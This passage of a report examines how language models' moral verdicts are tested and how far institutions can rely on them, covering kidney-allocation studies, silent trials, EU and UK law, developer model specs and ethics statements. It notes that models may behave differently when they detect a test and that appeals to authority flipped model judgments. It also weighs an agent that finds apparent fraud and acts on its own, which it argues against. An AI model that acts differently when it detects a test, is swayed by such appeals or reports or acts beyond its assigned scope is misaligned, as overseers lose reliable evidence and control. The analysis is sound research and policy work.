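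A year later, three of the same researchers reached an apparently opposite result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, for 19 configurations in all. In the test scenario, patients A and B both need a kidney and will probably die within a year without one. They are alike except that B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs. B has since stopped, and B's doctor expects both patients to do equally well.

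In an earlier study with the same questions, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A, but the models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of trials. In a related set of cases, the models held patients responsible for their own behaviour almost exactly as much as people did (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale). But they thought it was more unfair to let that behaviour decide who got the kidney, rating the unfairness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

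That isn't obviously a mistake. Many philosophers would side with the models, and Hosseini and colleagues say they are describing the difference without endorsing either view. The models were also more responsive than people to whether the patients could have known the risk. The models chose A in 24.2% of trials when both patients knew the risk, and in 7.5% when neither had easy access to the information.

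The results depended on the details, though. When each question came in a separate prompt instead of one long session, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A and never chose at random, so a hospital that switched models could go from choosing patients at random to penalizing past smoking. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning decided at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but in 85% of hip replacement trials it chose the patient who had never smoked. That difference may be justified, since smoking makes hip surgery riskier, but nobody could have predicted the hip results from the kidney results.

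Someone who had read only the first study might have concluded that models never hesitate over who should get an organ. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the studies' different results to their cases. In the first study, patients differed in ways that people commonly treat as relevant, such as age and health, whereas in the second they differed only in past behaviour, with its medical effects removed. This explanation is incomplete, because some pairs in the first study also differed only in drinking, and the models still chose the lighter drinker. The results may also have differed because the second study stated that both patients would do equally well, or because it used mostly newer models.

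For the models tested, these findings rule out binding verdicts, because who lives would depend on which model the hospital had bought and whether its software sent the questions together or separately. They also rule out having the model recommend a single patient in contested cases, because the doctor would not see the disagreement or how much weight the model had given to one factor. A second opinion might be acceptable if the doctor had already decided and could see the model's reasons, but it would add little in easy cases, where model and doctor would nearly always agree. Neither study tested how well models list considerations, so the findings don't settle whether to use them for that. A newer model might do better, but its developer would have to show that with new tests.

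### Objections to testing without using

Models already give moral advice. Elkins and Chun mention people asking chatbots whether to report a colleague or break a confidence. If researchers study only invented cases, nobody measures what happens to those people. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news release (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini says of AI systems that "it's becoming essential to understand their behavior" because people and organisations increasingly rely on them for decisions.

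This is a sound objection to keeping research in the laboratory permanently. But researchers can study advice that people are already getting without exposing anyone to more of it. With users' consent, they could collect real conversations and ask a month later what each person did and how it turned out. Some questions need an experiment, such as whether people who consult a chatbot make up with their friends more often than people who don't. A trial with willing adults and minor quarrels could be justified once the model had passed tests on invented cases, but a trial with transplant patients would be much harder to justify.

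Results on laboratory cases often won't predict results on real ones. Elkins and Chun concede that few people would naturally produce their longer wordings, so a model that fails on them might do better with ordinary users. A failure on artificial prompts is therefore a weaker warning than a failure on real ones. But the same doubt weakens a pass even more, and an institution needs a pass to rely on the model. Anyone who thinks test cases are a poor guide to real ones has less reason to deploy a model that passed, and good reason to test it on real cases before acting on its verdicts.

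*Models may act differently when tested.* Hosseini and colleagues gave each model numbered questions and rating scales, as if it were a participant in a psychology study, and a model could easily detect that this was a test. The drop from 83% to 64% shows that the format changed the verdicts, but the results don't show whether detecting a test also changed them. If models behave better when tested, a pass is weaker evidence that they will behave well in ordinary use, though a failure is still informative. Researchers can reduce this problem by taking prompts from ordinary use.

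*People can exploit published weaknesses.* If a landlord learns that a certain sentence shifts a model's verdict in landlords' favor, the landlord can add it to every complaint. This helps only if the verdict affects the decision, so the risk is highest when verdicts are binding and close to zero in a purely diagnostic study. If researchers kept the weakness secret, landlords could still find the sentence by trial and error, and tenants would have no way of knowing about it. A reasonable compromise is to tell the developer first, then publish the type of weakness and how often it occurs, but withhold the most effective wordings. Keeping some test cases private also stops developers from training on them.

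### Recording verdicts without acting on them

Medicine has a method, the *silent trial*, that addresses several of these objections. A model receives real cases as they arrive and researchers record its output, but the people making the decisions never see it. Because nobody's treatment depends on the model, a silent trial still counts as diagnostic evaluation.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe such a trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

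The model scored 0.90 on images held back from the original collection. The team ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, and it scored 0.50 on 523 kidneys. At the team's chosen cut-off, it flagged every kidney as obstructed, though 387 were not.

The new patients were younger, and the obstructions were more often on the right side, but these differences explained little. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. After the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it scored 0.91. The failure put no child at risk, because the doctors had treated everyone as usual. The problem would have been easy to miss in a laboratory, where all the images came from the same collection.

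A hospital ethics committee could do something similar with moral verdicts. It would fix the model version and the prompt in advance, run each real case through the model with the patient's identifying details removed, and have the answers withheld until it had decided the case. Researchers could then count how often the verdict changed when they repeated or reworded the prompt, and how often the answers identified a missing fact that the committee also found it needed. They could also list the considerations that the model and the committee each missed. The plan should specify who may disclose an answer early if it mentions something urgent, such as a relative nobody has contacted.

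Scoring the verdicts would be harder because no later event shows that an ethics committee was right, whereas Kwong and colleagues could wait to see which children had surgery. Agreement with the committee would show only that the model can predict the committee's decisions. Independent reviewers could partly solve this by comparing the committee's reasons with the model's without knowing which are which, though fluent writing could sway them.

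A silent trial also can't show how people would respond to the model, since nobody sees its output. That takes a further stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages for AI that helps doctors choose heart drugs:

1. Tests on past records.
2. Tests on records from other places and periods.
3. A silent trial.
4. Small studies of how clinicians use the system.
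5. A randomized trial against ordinary prescribing.
6. Monitoring after adoption.

The order would suit moral advice too. The first three stages would measure the model, and the rest would measure the people who use it. Medical practice is less settled than the list suggests. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce and monitor AI, found that methods for silent trials vary and that nobody has standardised them.

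The number of cases also limits what a silent trial can prove. The rent-sharing app could collect 300 disputes in an hour. An ethics committee that hears 50 cases a year would need six years to reach that number, and the hospital would probably have replaced the model long before then.

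## Limits already set by law and by AI developers

Even if a hospital's model did well in a silent trial, the hospital would still have to check whether the law lets it act on the model's verdicts. The laws described here cover decisions with serious consequences for someone, such as who gets a job or a loan. None mentions moral judgment, so a model's verdict comes under them only when it feeds into such a decision. Developers do address moral judgment directly in the standards they publish for their models' behavior, but they can change those standards whenever they like.

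### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the nearest thing in European law to a limit on binding use. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

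Suppose Ana and Ben live in Dublin and the rent-sharing app charges Ben's card half a month's rent. That may or may not count as a significant effect. If it does, the company could probably rely on Ben's consent, but it would have to let him bring in a human, give his side and contest the charge, though perhaps only after he has paid. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists human intervention among the possible safeguards. The article doesn't require the company to show that half was a fair amount, or that the model would have chosen the same amount if Ben had told the story.

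A lot depends on the word "solely". ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, guidance from the British privacy regulator on an older version of UK law, gives two conditions for the restriction: no human involvement, and a legal or similarly significant effect. A company can't escape the rule just by hiring someone to click "approve". European regulators advised in 2018 that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The app's employee, who has nine seconds per charge, would probably fail that test.

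In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract, even though a person at the bank formally decides. The same reasoning could bring some advisory uses of AI moral judgments under Article 22, though courts would have to extend it beyond credit.

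Article 22 of the GDPR remains in force in the EU, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the UK has replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The UK test is now whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, grading exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them. The Act also calls for overseers to be aware that they may rely on the system too much.

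These duties don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices.

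According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the human oversight duty for the listed uses has been postponed but is otherwise unchanged. The delay came partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

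According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the rules for classifying systems and the duties of makers and users. So in December 2026, an employer in the EU can use a language model to rank job applicants without providing the human oversight that the Act will require, though the GDPR still applies. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI started on schedule in August 2026. It offers modest protection, since people who knew that their advice came from ChatGPT mostly followed it anyway.

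### Health insurers and judges

California sets a much blunter limit on health insurers. Under the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, they may not let AI deny, delay or change a patient's care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional has to make that decision, but insurers can still let software approve care. This difference is sensible because wrongly refusing a scan can lead to a patient's death, which is worse than wasting money on a scan the patient didn't need.

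The law concerns medical necessity, which is mostly a clinical question. It wouldn't stop a hospital from asking a model which of two equally sick patients has the better claim to a kidney.

Courts have relied more on guidance than on statutes. The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI to its judges in December 2023 and has updated it since. It says judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name, and it recommended against using chatbots for legal analysis. A judge who asked a chatbot which parent had behaved worse, and then reached an independent decision, would be going against this advice but not necessarily breaking a law. The guidance does settle one of the objections to advisory use, because judges can't pass responsibility for their judgments to a model.

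### Terms of use

Developers can also limit by contract how customers use their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, education, credit, insurance, medicine, law and migration. A rent dispute arguably counts as housing. If it does, the app that charges Ben's card would have broken OpenAI's terms wherever Ben lived.

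Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar requirement for fields such as law, health care and insurance. A qualified professional had to review the model's advice or decision before it became final, and the customer had to disclose that it used AI. This applied only when the output went to consumers, not to other businesses. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that a newer edition, in force since 12 November 2026, tightened the rules on weapons software, surveillance, election targeting and AI-controlled hardware. Anyone building a product has to check the current text, because these terms change about once a year.

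Such terms can take effect long before a law does, and they apply in countries that have no AI law. But if a customer breaks them, cutting off the customer's access doesn't get Ben his money back. Developers also struggle to police people who download an open-weight model and run it privately.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic want models to handle moral questions

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that when users ask ChatGPT whether to break up with a boyfriend, as they often do, it shouldn't give an answer but should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons. OpenAI meant this approach for high-stakes personal decisions in general. It is close to the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed.

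OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, its fullest account of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example about someone who might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility and help the person reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

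In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI wanted models to help users make their own best decisions without steering them. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) compared the assistant to a conscientious employee who may politely push back but respects the user's final decision. If someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the assistant should help without adding its own moral judgment.

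Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, puts more weight on the model's character. In it, Askell and Carlsmith say that Anthropic generally favours cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules. They want Claude to speak frankly and to treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them. They also want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that a small nudge in each conversation could shift opinion across a society.

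The two companies agree most closely on whether a model should *act* on its own moral judgment. OpenAI's October 2025 edition ruled out "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", giving whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. The rule had the highest level of authority, so no user or customer could switch it off. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the general principle behind it: benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The 2026 edition has replaced the 2025 text. Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found them philosophically and practically similar. The new one adds a section on human oversight.

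Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to put not undermining human oversight above acting ethically, even when it is confident in its reasoning. Their reason is that training is imperfect, so any given Claude might have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to catch this. They don't think oversight matters more than being good. But if a model could override its overseers whenever it was confident, they would have the least control over it when its values were bad.

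Claude can decline even Anthropic's instructions if it finds them sufficiently unethical, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Under its constitution, Claude should be open about declining, as a "transparent conscientious objector". Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

A refusal is a case of binding use, but usually a mild one. The user can argue, go to another chatbot or do the task by hand, whereas Ben can't undo a charge on his card as easily.

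Both documents describe how developers intend their models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI still concedes in the newest Model Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and Askell and Carlsmith make a similar admission about Claude. A developer can sincerely want a model not to steer people and still release one that tells both sides of a quarrel that they are right.

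### A user who asks whether to report a colleague

A nurse tells a chatbot that a colleague signed for a count of controlled drugs without doing it, and asks whether to report him.

Article 22 doesn't apply because the nurse makes the decision. The AI Act's high-risk rules probably won't apply in 2027 either, since the listed uses don't include a general chatbot answering a private question. The law therefore allows the chatbot to answer "yes, report him", as long as the nurse knows it is an AI.

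The developers' documents point towards a more careful reply. A model following OpenAI's approach would help the nurse think through the risk to patients, the chance of an innocent explanation and any professional duty to report. The nurse can look up whether there is such a duty, and the answer could settle the matter. Claude might be franker about which way the considerations point. Neither approach would justify contacting the colleague or the hospital unasked. In a very similar example from OpenAI's October 2025 edition, a user has trouble with a peer, and the assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer but must never message them on its own initiative.

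If the hospital asked a model whether to discipline the colleague, the AI Act's oversight duty would apply from December 2027, because the Act's high-risk list includes decisions about promotion and dismissal. Article 22 of the GDPR would already apply if nobody reviewed the model's verdict.

### A hospital committee with a ranked list

Suppose a transplant committee in the EU uses a model to rank six patients for one kidney. If the members discuss each patient and sometimes depart from the ranking, a person is deciding and Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply. If they have chosen the top-ranked patient in all of the last 200 cases, a patient's lawyer could cite the SCHUFA ruling and argue that the ranking is itself the decision. If that argument succeeded, the hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, because the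 decision uses health data.

It is less clear whether the AI Act would treat the system as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes emergency triage, but managing a kidney waiting list isn't emergency triage. The system could still qualify if a public authority used it to judge who is eligible for health care, or if it counted as part of a medical device. The oversight duty would apply from December 2027 in the first case and from August 2028 in the second. Human review would satisfy OpenAI's 2025 terms. The Californian law is about insurers, so it wouldn't apply here.

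In December 2026 the hospital may show the committee the list, as long as the committee really makes the decision. This rule is more permissive than the evidence supports. A committee that sees only a ranking can't tell whether another model would have reversed it, as could happen in the kidney experiments. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, which might one day cover this problem, but nobody has yet settled what accuracy means for a moral ranking. A cautious hospital would have to set stricter rules itself, such as having committee members write down their own order before they see the list.

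### An agent that finds apparent fraud

A company gives an AI agent access to its accounts and email so the agent can reconcile invoices. The agent finds monthly payments to a supplier that has no website or employees and uses the finance director's home address.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 edition, the agent has to stay within the scope it agreed with the user, even if going beyond it would seem to be in the user's interest. It can tell the user what it found, but it can't email the police or the company's auditors on its own initiative. Claude may also openly refuse to continue with work that looks like part of a fraud, but Anthropic too wants it to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Askell and Carlsmith accept that reporting serious misconduct could be right in principle, but they don't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet, and society has no established way of handling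 such reports.

The arithmetic supports these limits. Suppose agents check the accounts of a million companies, and one in a thousand contains a serious fraud. Even an agent that spots 95% of the frauds and wrongly suspects only 2% of the honest companies would make 950 correct reports and 19,980 false ones, so fewer than one report in twenty would be right. A false report might concern payments to a director's spouse who does the company's translations from home with the board's approval. People wrongly accused might lose their jobs or their customers before anyone checked.

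The rule also has a drawback. If the finance director committing the fraud is the agent's user, the agent may report it only to the director. OpenAI does have people who review conversations that its monitoring flags. In the October 2025 edition, it said it might refer some cases to the police, but only those involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, which would exclude an ordinary fraud.

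A company can avoid most of this problem by instructing the agent in advance to send suspicious invoices to a named person outside the finance department. The agent then follows an instruction when it reports them, and a person decides what they mean.

The law adds few restrictions if the agent only reports. The AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. But if the agent froze the payments itself and the supplier was a self-employed translator who depended on them, that could well be a solely automated decision with a significant effect, which the translator would have a right to contest under Article 22 of the GDPR.

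## How to state these limits in a research ethics statement

A researcher who tests a model's moral verdicts controls how the paper describes the results, though not what a hospital or a rent-sharing company does with them. The paper's *ethics statement* sets out its ethical risks and the uses its results do not support. Suppose a company tells a buyer that its model's verdicts "survive 92.5% of edits", a figure it could take from the surface edits in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit study. The buyer could learn from a good ethics statement that moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed about three times as many verdicts as the surface edits did.

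Many papers also have a limitations section. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) distinguishes this section, which covers what the results show and how confident anyone can be in them, from an ethics analysis, which covers what the researchers ought to do and whom their work might harm. In a study of rent disputes, "we tested only four models" is a limitation, while "nobody should charge a tenant based on these verdicts" belongs in the ethics statement. The ethics statement is more convincing if the authors explain which limitation supports it.

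### From NeurIPS 2020 to the current rules

Ethics statements spread through machine learning after 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required a "broader impact statement" in every submission, which didn't count towards the page limit. Reviewers could flag a paper for separate ethics reviewers. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official guidance as limited, though the guidance included a note for theoretical researchers who foresaw no effect on society from their work.

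*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) reports that the NeurIPS organisers later concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist, and it still uses one. Authors place it after the references, and NeurIPS rejects any paper without one before review. NeurIPS (2025) told authors that they didn't need a section titled "broader impacts". In the 2026 track for evaluations, limitations count towards the nine-page limit, but authors can put ethical considerations in an appendix. Someone who publishes a new moral test there can therefore follow the rules and still put the main warning where few readers will look.

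Conferences on language processing ask for more in the paper itself. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the Association for Computational Linguistics, based its checklist largely on the one from NeurIPS 2021, but it also expects authors to discuss the limitations of their work and its possible effects on society, good or bad.

ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, has invited an optional ethics statement of up to one page, which doesn't count toward the paper's length limit. FAccT, where Dickerson and colleagues presented their kidney study, has also encouraged authors to discuss ethical considerations. Conferences often change these rules, so authors should check the current call for papers.

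### What authors write

Authors can follow a rule requiring an ethics statement without writing anything useful. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of papers on AI and music, found that many authors wrote no ethics statement or covered only some of the relevant harms. Others wrote one but didn't engage with the ethical implications of their own work. Papers on moral judgment raise different problems, but their authors could just as easily write a general warning.

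Researchers now generally include a limitations section where one is required. EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, has required one since 2022. That year, Jessie Smith and colleagues published REAL ML, a set of guided activities that help machine-learning researchers recognise, explore and describe the limitations of their work. They developed it with 30 researchers, when the field had no settled norms for discussing limitations.

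*What Limits Us?* (2026) examined the limitations sections of 16,067 papers from ACL and EMNLP. Since the requirement began, only 95 papers (0.6%) have lacked a dedicated section, and 50 of those discussed limitations elsewhere. Nearly all authors now write about limitations, so REAL ML is now useful mainly for improving what they write.

Smith has since worked with another group on *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which gives broader advice. It tells researchers to begin a project, before collecting any data, by writing down the model's intended use and its "explicit, specific" inappropriate uses. This is good advice for moral tests, because a researcher who lists the tempting misuses early can still add an experiment that bears on one of them.

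### Which uses the authors rule out

Papers on moral judgment vary a lot in how clearly they warn readers. In *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), 20 models judged 1,730 dilemmas, such as whether to tell a sister-in-law that her husband is cheating. The ethics statement warns against treating any model as a "standard-bearer" and adds that "caution should be taken" in real-world applications. This wording is too general to rule out specific uses, such as a hospital letting a model rank its patients.

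Elsewhere in the paper, Yuan and colleagues warn much more firmly that relying on models to resolve contentious issues on their own is undesirable, and unethical in critical applications. Their results support this warning, since even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most consistent model, chose the same action under all four versions of the question in only 82.7% of the dilemmas. If the ethics statement had included that figure and the firmer warning, readers would have known what to be cautious about.

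Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) present *CLASH*, a test with 345 long dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government. They call their contribution "methodological and diagnostic" and warn that a high score could falsely assure people that a model is safe to use. They add that nobody should decide to deploy a model in a high-stakes setting based on these scores alone.

This rules out a particular mistake, but it doesn't distinguish between giving advice and making decisions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva have a similar problem when they say that models should not replace human judgment or serve as "standalone ethical advisors". That clearly excludes the app that charges Ben's card, but it's unclear whether it also excludes Ana reading a chatbot's verdict and then making up her own mind.

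In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), Choi, Yang and colleagues added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas and compared the choices of people and models. They call the dilemmas a "diagnostic setting" and reject using the data or findings as a standalone decision-making tool in high-stakes settings without domain expertise, input from those affected and meaningful human oversight. The word "standalone" makes this limit unclear, because a tool that people meaningfully oversee isn't standalone. A hospital could read the statement as permission to use the model with a doctor present, or as a ban on relying on it at all.

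### Reasons from the results

A warning is easier to take seriously when it cites the result behind it. CLASH contains a good example that its ethics statement leaves out. Models read about a "Character A" with certain values and had to predict whether A would find an action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". GPT-5 was right 86.1% of the time overall. When the character gave equal weight to both sides, so that "ambiguous" was the right answer, its accuracy was 24.1%, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

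A buyer who saw only the overall score wouldn't know that GPT-5 usually gave a firm answer when the character had none. The score also concerns what a character would accept, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can follow someone else's values, not that it can judge what is right.

Choi and colleagues explain their warning by saying that a model's suggestions may sound persuasive while reflecting its own priorities. They could have made this risk much clearer by citing one of their results. People chose one of the two added options 60.4% of the time when a person had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. The models chose one 41.0% of the time when a person had written them and 82.0% when GPT-5 had.

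The human and GPT-5 options came from different dilemmas, so differences between the dilemmas may explain part of the increase. Even so, the result is a reason against having one model propose solutions and another pick the best. A company might treat the second model as an independent check, when its choices may simply reflect a bias toward the way models write.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues make the best use of their own results. Their model had become more consistent without becoming a better judge, and they explain how that could hurt someone. If people used it as a moral adviser, it would confidently defend whatever premises they supplied, and a consistency test would hide the problem. They add that the same training could produce persuasive arguments for a verdict somebody had already chosen.

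One way to spot a generic warning is to imagine pasting it into another paper. Yuan and colleagues' call for caution would fit almost any study of AI, but the Google DeepMind warning would make sense only in a paper whose model had become more consistent.

### Whose morality, and what evidence is missing

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues are also the most open about whose morality their work reflects. All five ethical theories they assigned to the model come from Western philosophy. The novels that supplied the dilemmas reflect their period's views on class, gender and religion. The researchers point out that their tests rest on moral assumptions too, since the fable test accepts only one moral per fable.

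Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that Reddit posts reflect particular cultures and social backgrounds. The ethics statement in CLASH explains that language models drafted the actions, the reasons for and against them, and the character descriptions, and that people then checked and edited the drafts. It doesn't discuss which cultures the material reflects. According to the dataset description, two annotators who grew up outside the United States judged only 21% of the events to be specific to that country, which helps show where the stories could happen but not whose values shaped the characters.

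The statements are weakest on what evidence would justify using AI moral judgments. Lee and colleagues come closest to specifying it, calling for further tests in the relevant field, human oversight, and attention to legal and ethical standards. Choi and colleagues say who should be involved but not what those people would need to find out. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues say that decisiveness and consistency are not enough, but do not say what would be.

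People often follow bad advice, so an ethics statement that calls for human oversight should include a way to test that oversight, such as a trial that compares reviewers with and without the model.

### Release and misuse

Authors also have to decide what to publish. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues withhold their trained models. Their paper explains the training method, so a determined company could train something similar, but nobody can download the finished model and put it in an advice app. Other researchers also can't check the original models for faults the team missed. That trade-off seems reasonable, because the main finding concerns the training method, which others can test on their own models.

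Privacy can also limit what researchers release. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva worry that readers could identify Reddit users from unusual details in their posts, and their ethics statement restricts the dataset to authorised researchers. But in their methods section they promise to put the dilemmas, labels and verdicts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The public version may leave out the sensitive details, but they don't say so, and the people who wrote the posts would want to know.

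It is harder to decide whether to publish a weakness that others could exploit. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, recorded which ethical theories models used at each step of their reasoning, then tried to persuade the models to change their answers. Appeals to authority led the models to report a changed judgment in 39 of 40 attempts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use this finding to manipulate models, but say they published it to encourage defensive research and believe the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks.

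They don't explain how they reached that conclusion, though a decent argument supports it. A manipulator would probably try appealing to authority anyway, since it is an old trick, but developers may not know how often it works. The argument would be weaker for an unfamiliar method with exact wording that anyone could copy.

An author who publishes a weakness as a warning should say who already knows about it and who can fix it, because claiming that the danger already exists isn't enough. Smith and colleagues discuss Stanford researchers who trained a model to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The researchers said they were exposing something governments were already doing. Smith and colleagues object that the researchers didn't support this claim and may have introduced the technique themselves.

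### Agreement with the rest of the paper

An ethics statement does little good if the paper's abstract or conclusion contradicts it. Huang and colleagues propose a score for how consistently a model sticks to one ethical theory. In their conclusion they call it a "deployable diagnostic", then concede in the next paragraph that they haven't tested it in that role. Human annotators also gave almost identical average coherence ratings, between 81.2 and 81.3 out of 100, to the three groups of reasoning compared in the study. Huang and colleagues discuss this openly, but someone who read only the sentence about deployment would think the score was ready to deploy.

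*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) shows how to avoid this. It studies whether language models can write sound code for predicting risks, such as the risk that a child will come to harm if social workers don't step in. Past records are misleading because social workers did step in for some of the children. When the prompt described the setting, the newer models handled this problem correctly in 1,345 of 1,350 attempts.

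Zhang and Coston end their abstract by calling validity an early step in deciding whether to deploy such a system, and add that deployment also raises ethical, institutional and practical questions. Their ethics section repeats the point and warns that someone may take strong performance as a reason to use the system. Good results need this kind of warning more than bad ones do, because vendors would want to quote them and people are more likely to deploy a model that performed well.

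### A checklist

These comparisons suggest six questions for anyone who writes about a model's moral verdicts.

1. What did the study elicit, and how? Name the model versions, the permitted answers, the position of the instructions and whatever turned free text into a verdict. Say whether the model gave its own judgment or predicted somebody else's.
2. Which roles do the results not support? Consider listing considerations, giving a second opinion, making a recommendation and deciding the case. Give a result for each role you rule out, and say plainly if you didn't test a role.
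3. Whose morality do the data reflect? Include the people who wrote the cases, the people who labelled them and any model that drafted them.
4. What further evidence would a use need? Describe a test that somebody could carry out, with a result that would count against the use.
5. What will you release, and how could someone misuse it? Give the reasons for publishing as well as the reasons for holding back.
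6. Do the title, abstract and conclusion agree with the statement? Ask a colleague to read only the abstract and name the most ambitious use it seems to support. If the ethics statement rules out that use, rewrite the abstract.

The answers should usually fit on a page. If space is short, the answer to the second question is the most important to include, because a buyer or journalist can act on it without understanding the experiment.

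### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose van Nuenen and Sachdeva had written only that their results "should not be used for real decisions". Readers could fairly ask which decisions they meant, and why. The sentence would also cover too much, since the results are a good basis for at least one real decision, which is to reject a model that changes its verdict when the instructions move. A more specific version might read:

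> We asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault in disputes from an English-language Reddit forum, with five permitted answers, to learn when their verdicts change. The results do not support using these models to settle disputes automatically or showing users a single verdict as a recommendation. Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts in a sample balanced across four kinds of verdict. Retelling a dispute from another point of view, with a matching change of question and labels, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Of all the changes that followed our rewriting, 58% switched the narrator between blamed and cleared. We did not test whether the models can list relevant considerations. The disputes and answer labels come from one forum and do not represent people in general, and a steady verdict may still be wrong. Before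 using such a model to recommend verdicts, a company should test the current version with its own prompt on its own users' disputes, and show in a trial that people reject bad verdicts and decide better with the model than without it. Automatic decisions would also need an agreed definition of an error, a low enough error rate and a person with the power to reverse a decision.

The statement mentions the balanced sample because the 22.5% figure could otherwise mislead readers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts. Verdicts that blame the other party are the most stable and are much more common in the full collection, so the rate for ordinary posts is probably lower.

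The 22.5% figure is also less precise than it looks. The four models judged 100 unaltered posts, and 90 of the 400 verdicts changed. If all 400 were independent, the 95% range would be about 18% to 27%. But the models judged the same posts, and when one model's verdict on a post changes, another's may well change too. Counting only 100 independent cases widens the range to about 14% to 31%. Even 14% would be far too high for an app that charges people's cards.

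The statement deliberately omits some of the study's more striking figures. One is the 55% flip rate without instructions, which depends on how another model sorted the free-form replies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva name GPT-4.1-mini as the sorter in their methods section but Gemini in two of their tables, and they would need to resolve this discrepancy before relying on the figure. The statement also omits the flip rate for verdicts that blamed no one, because the paper gives two different values.

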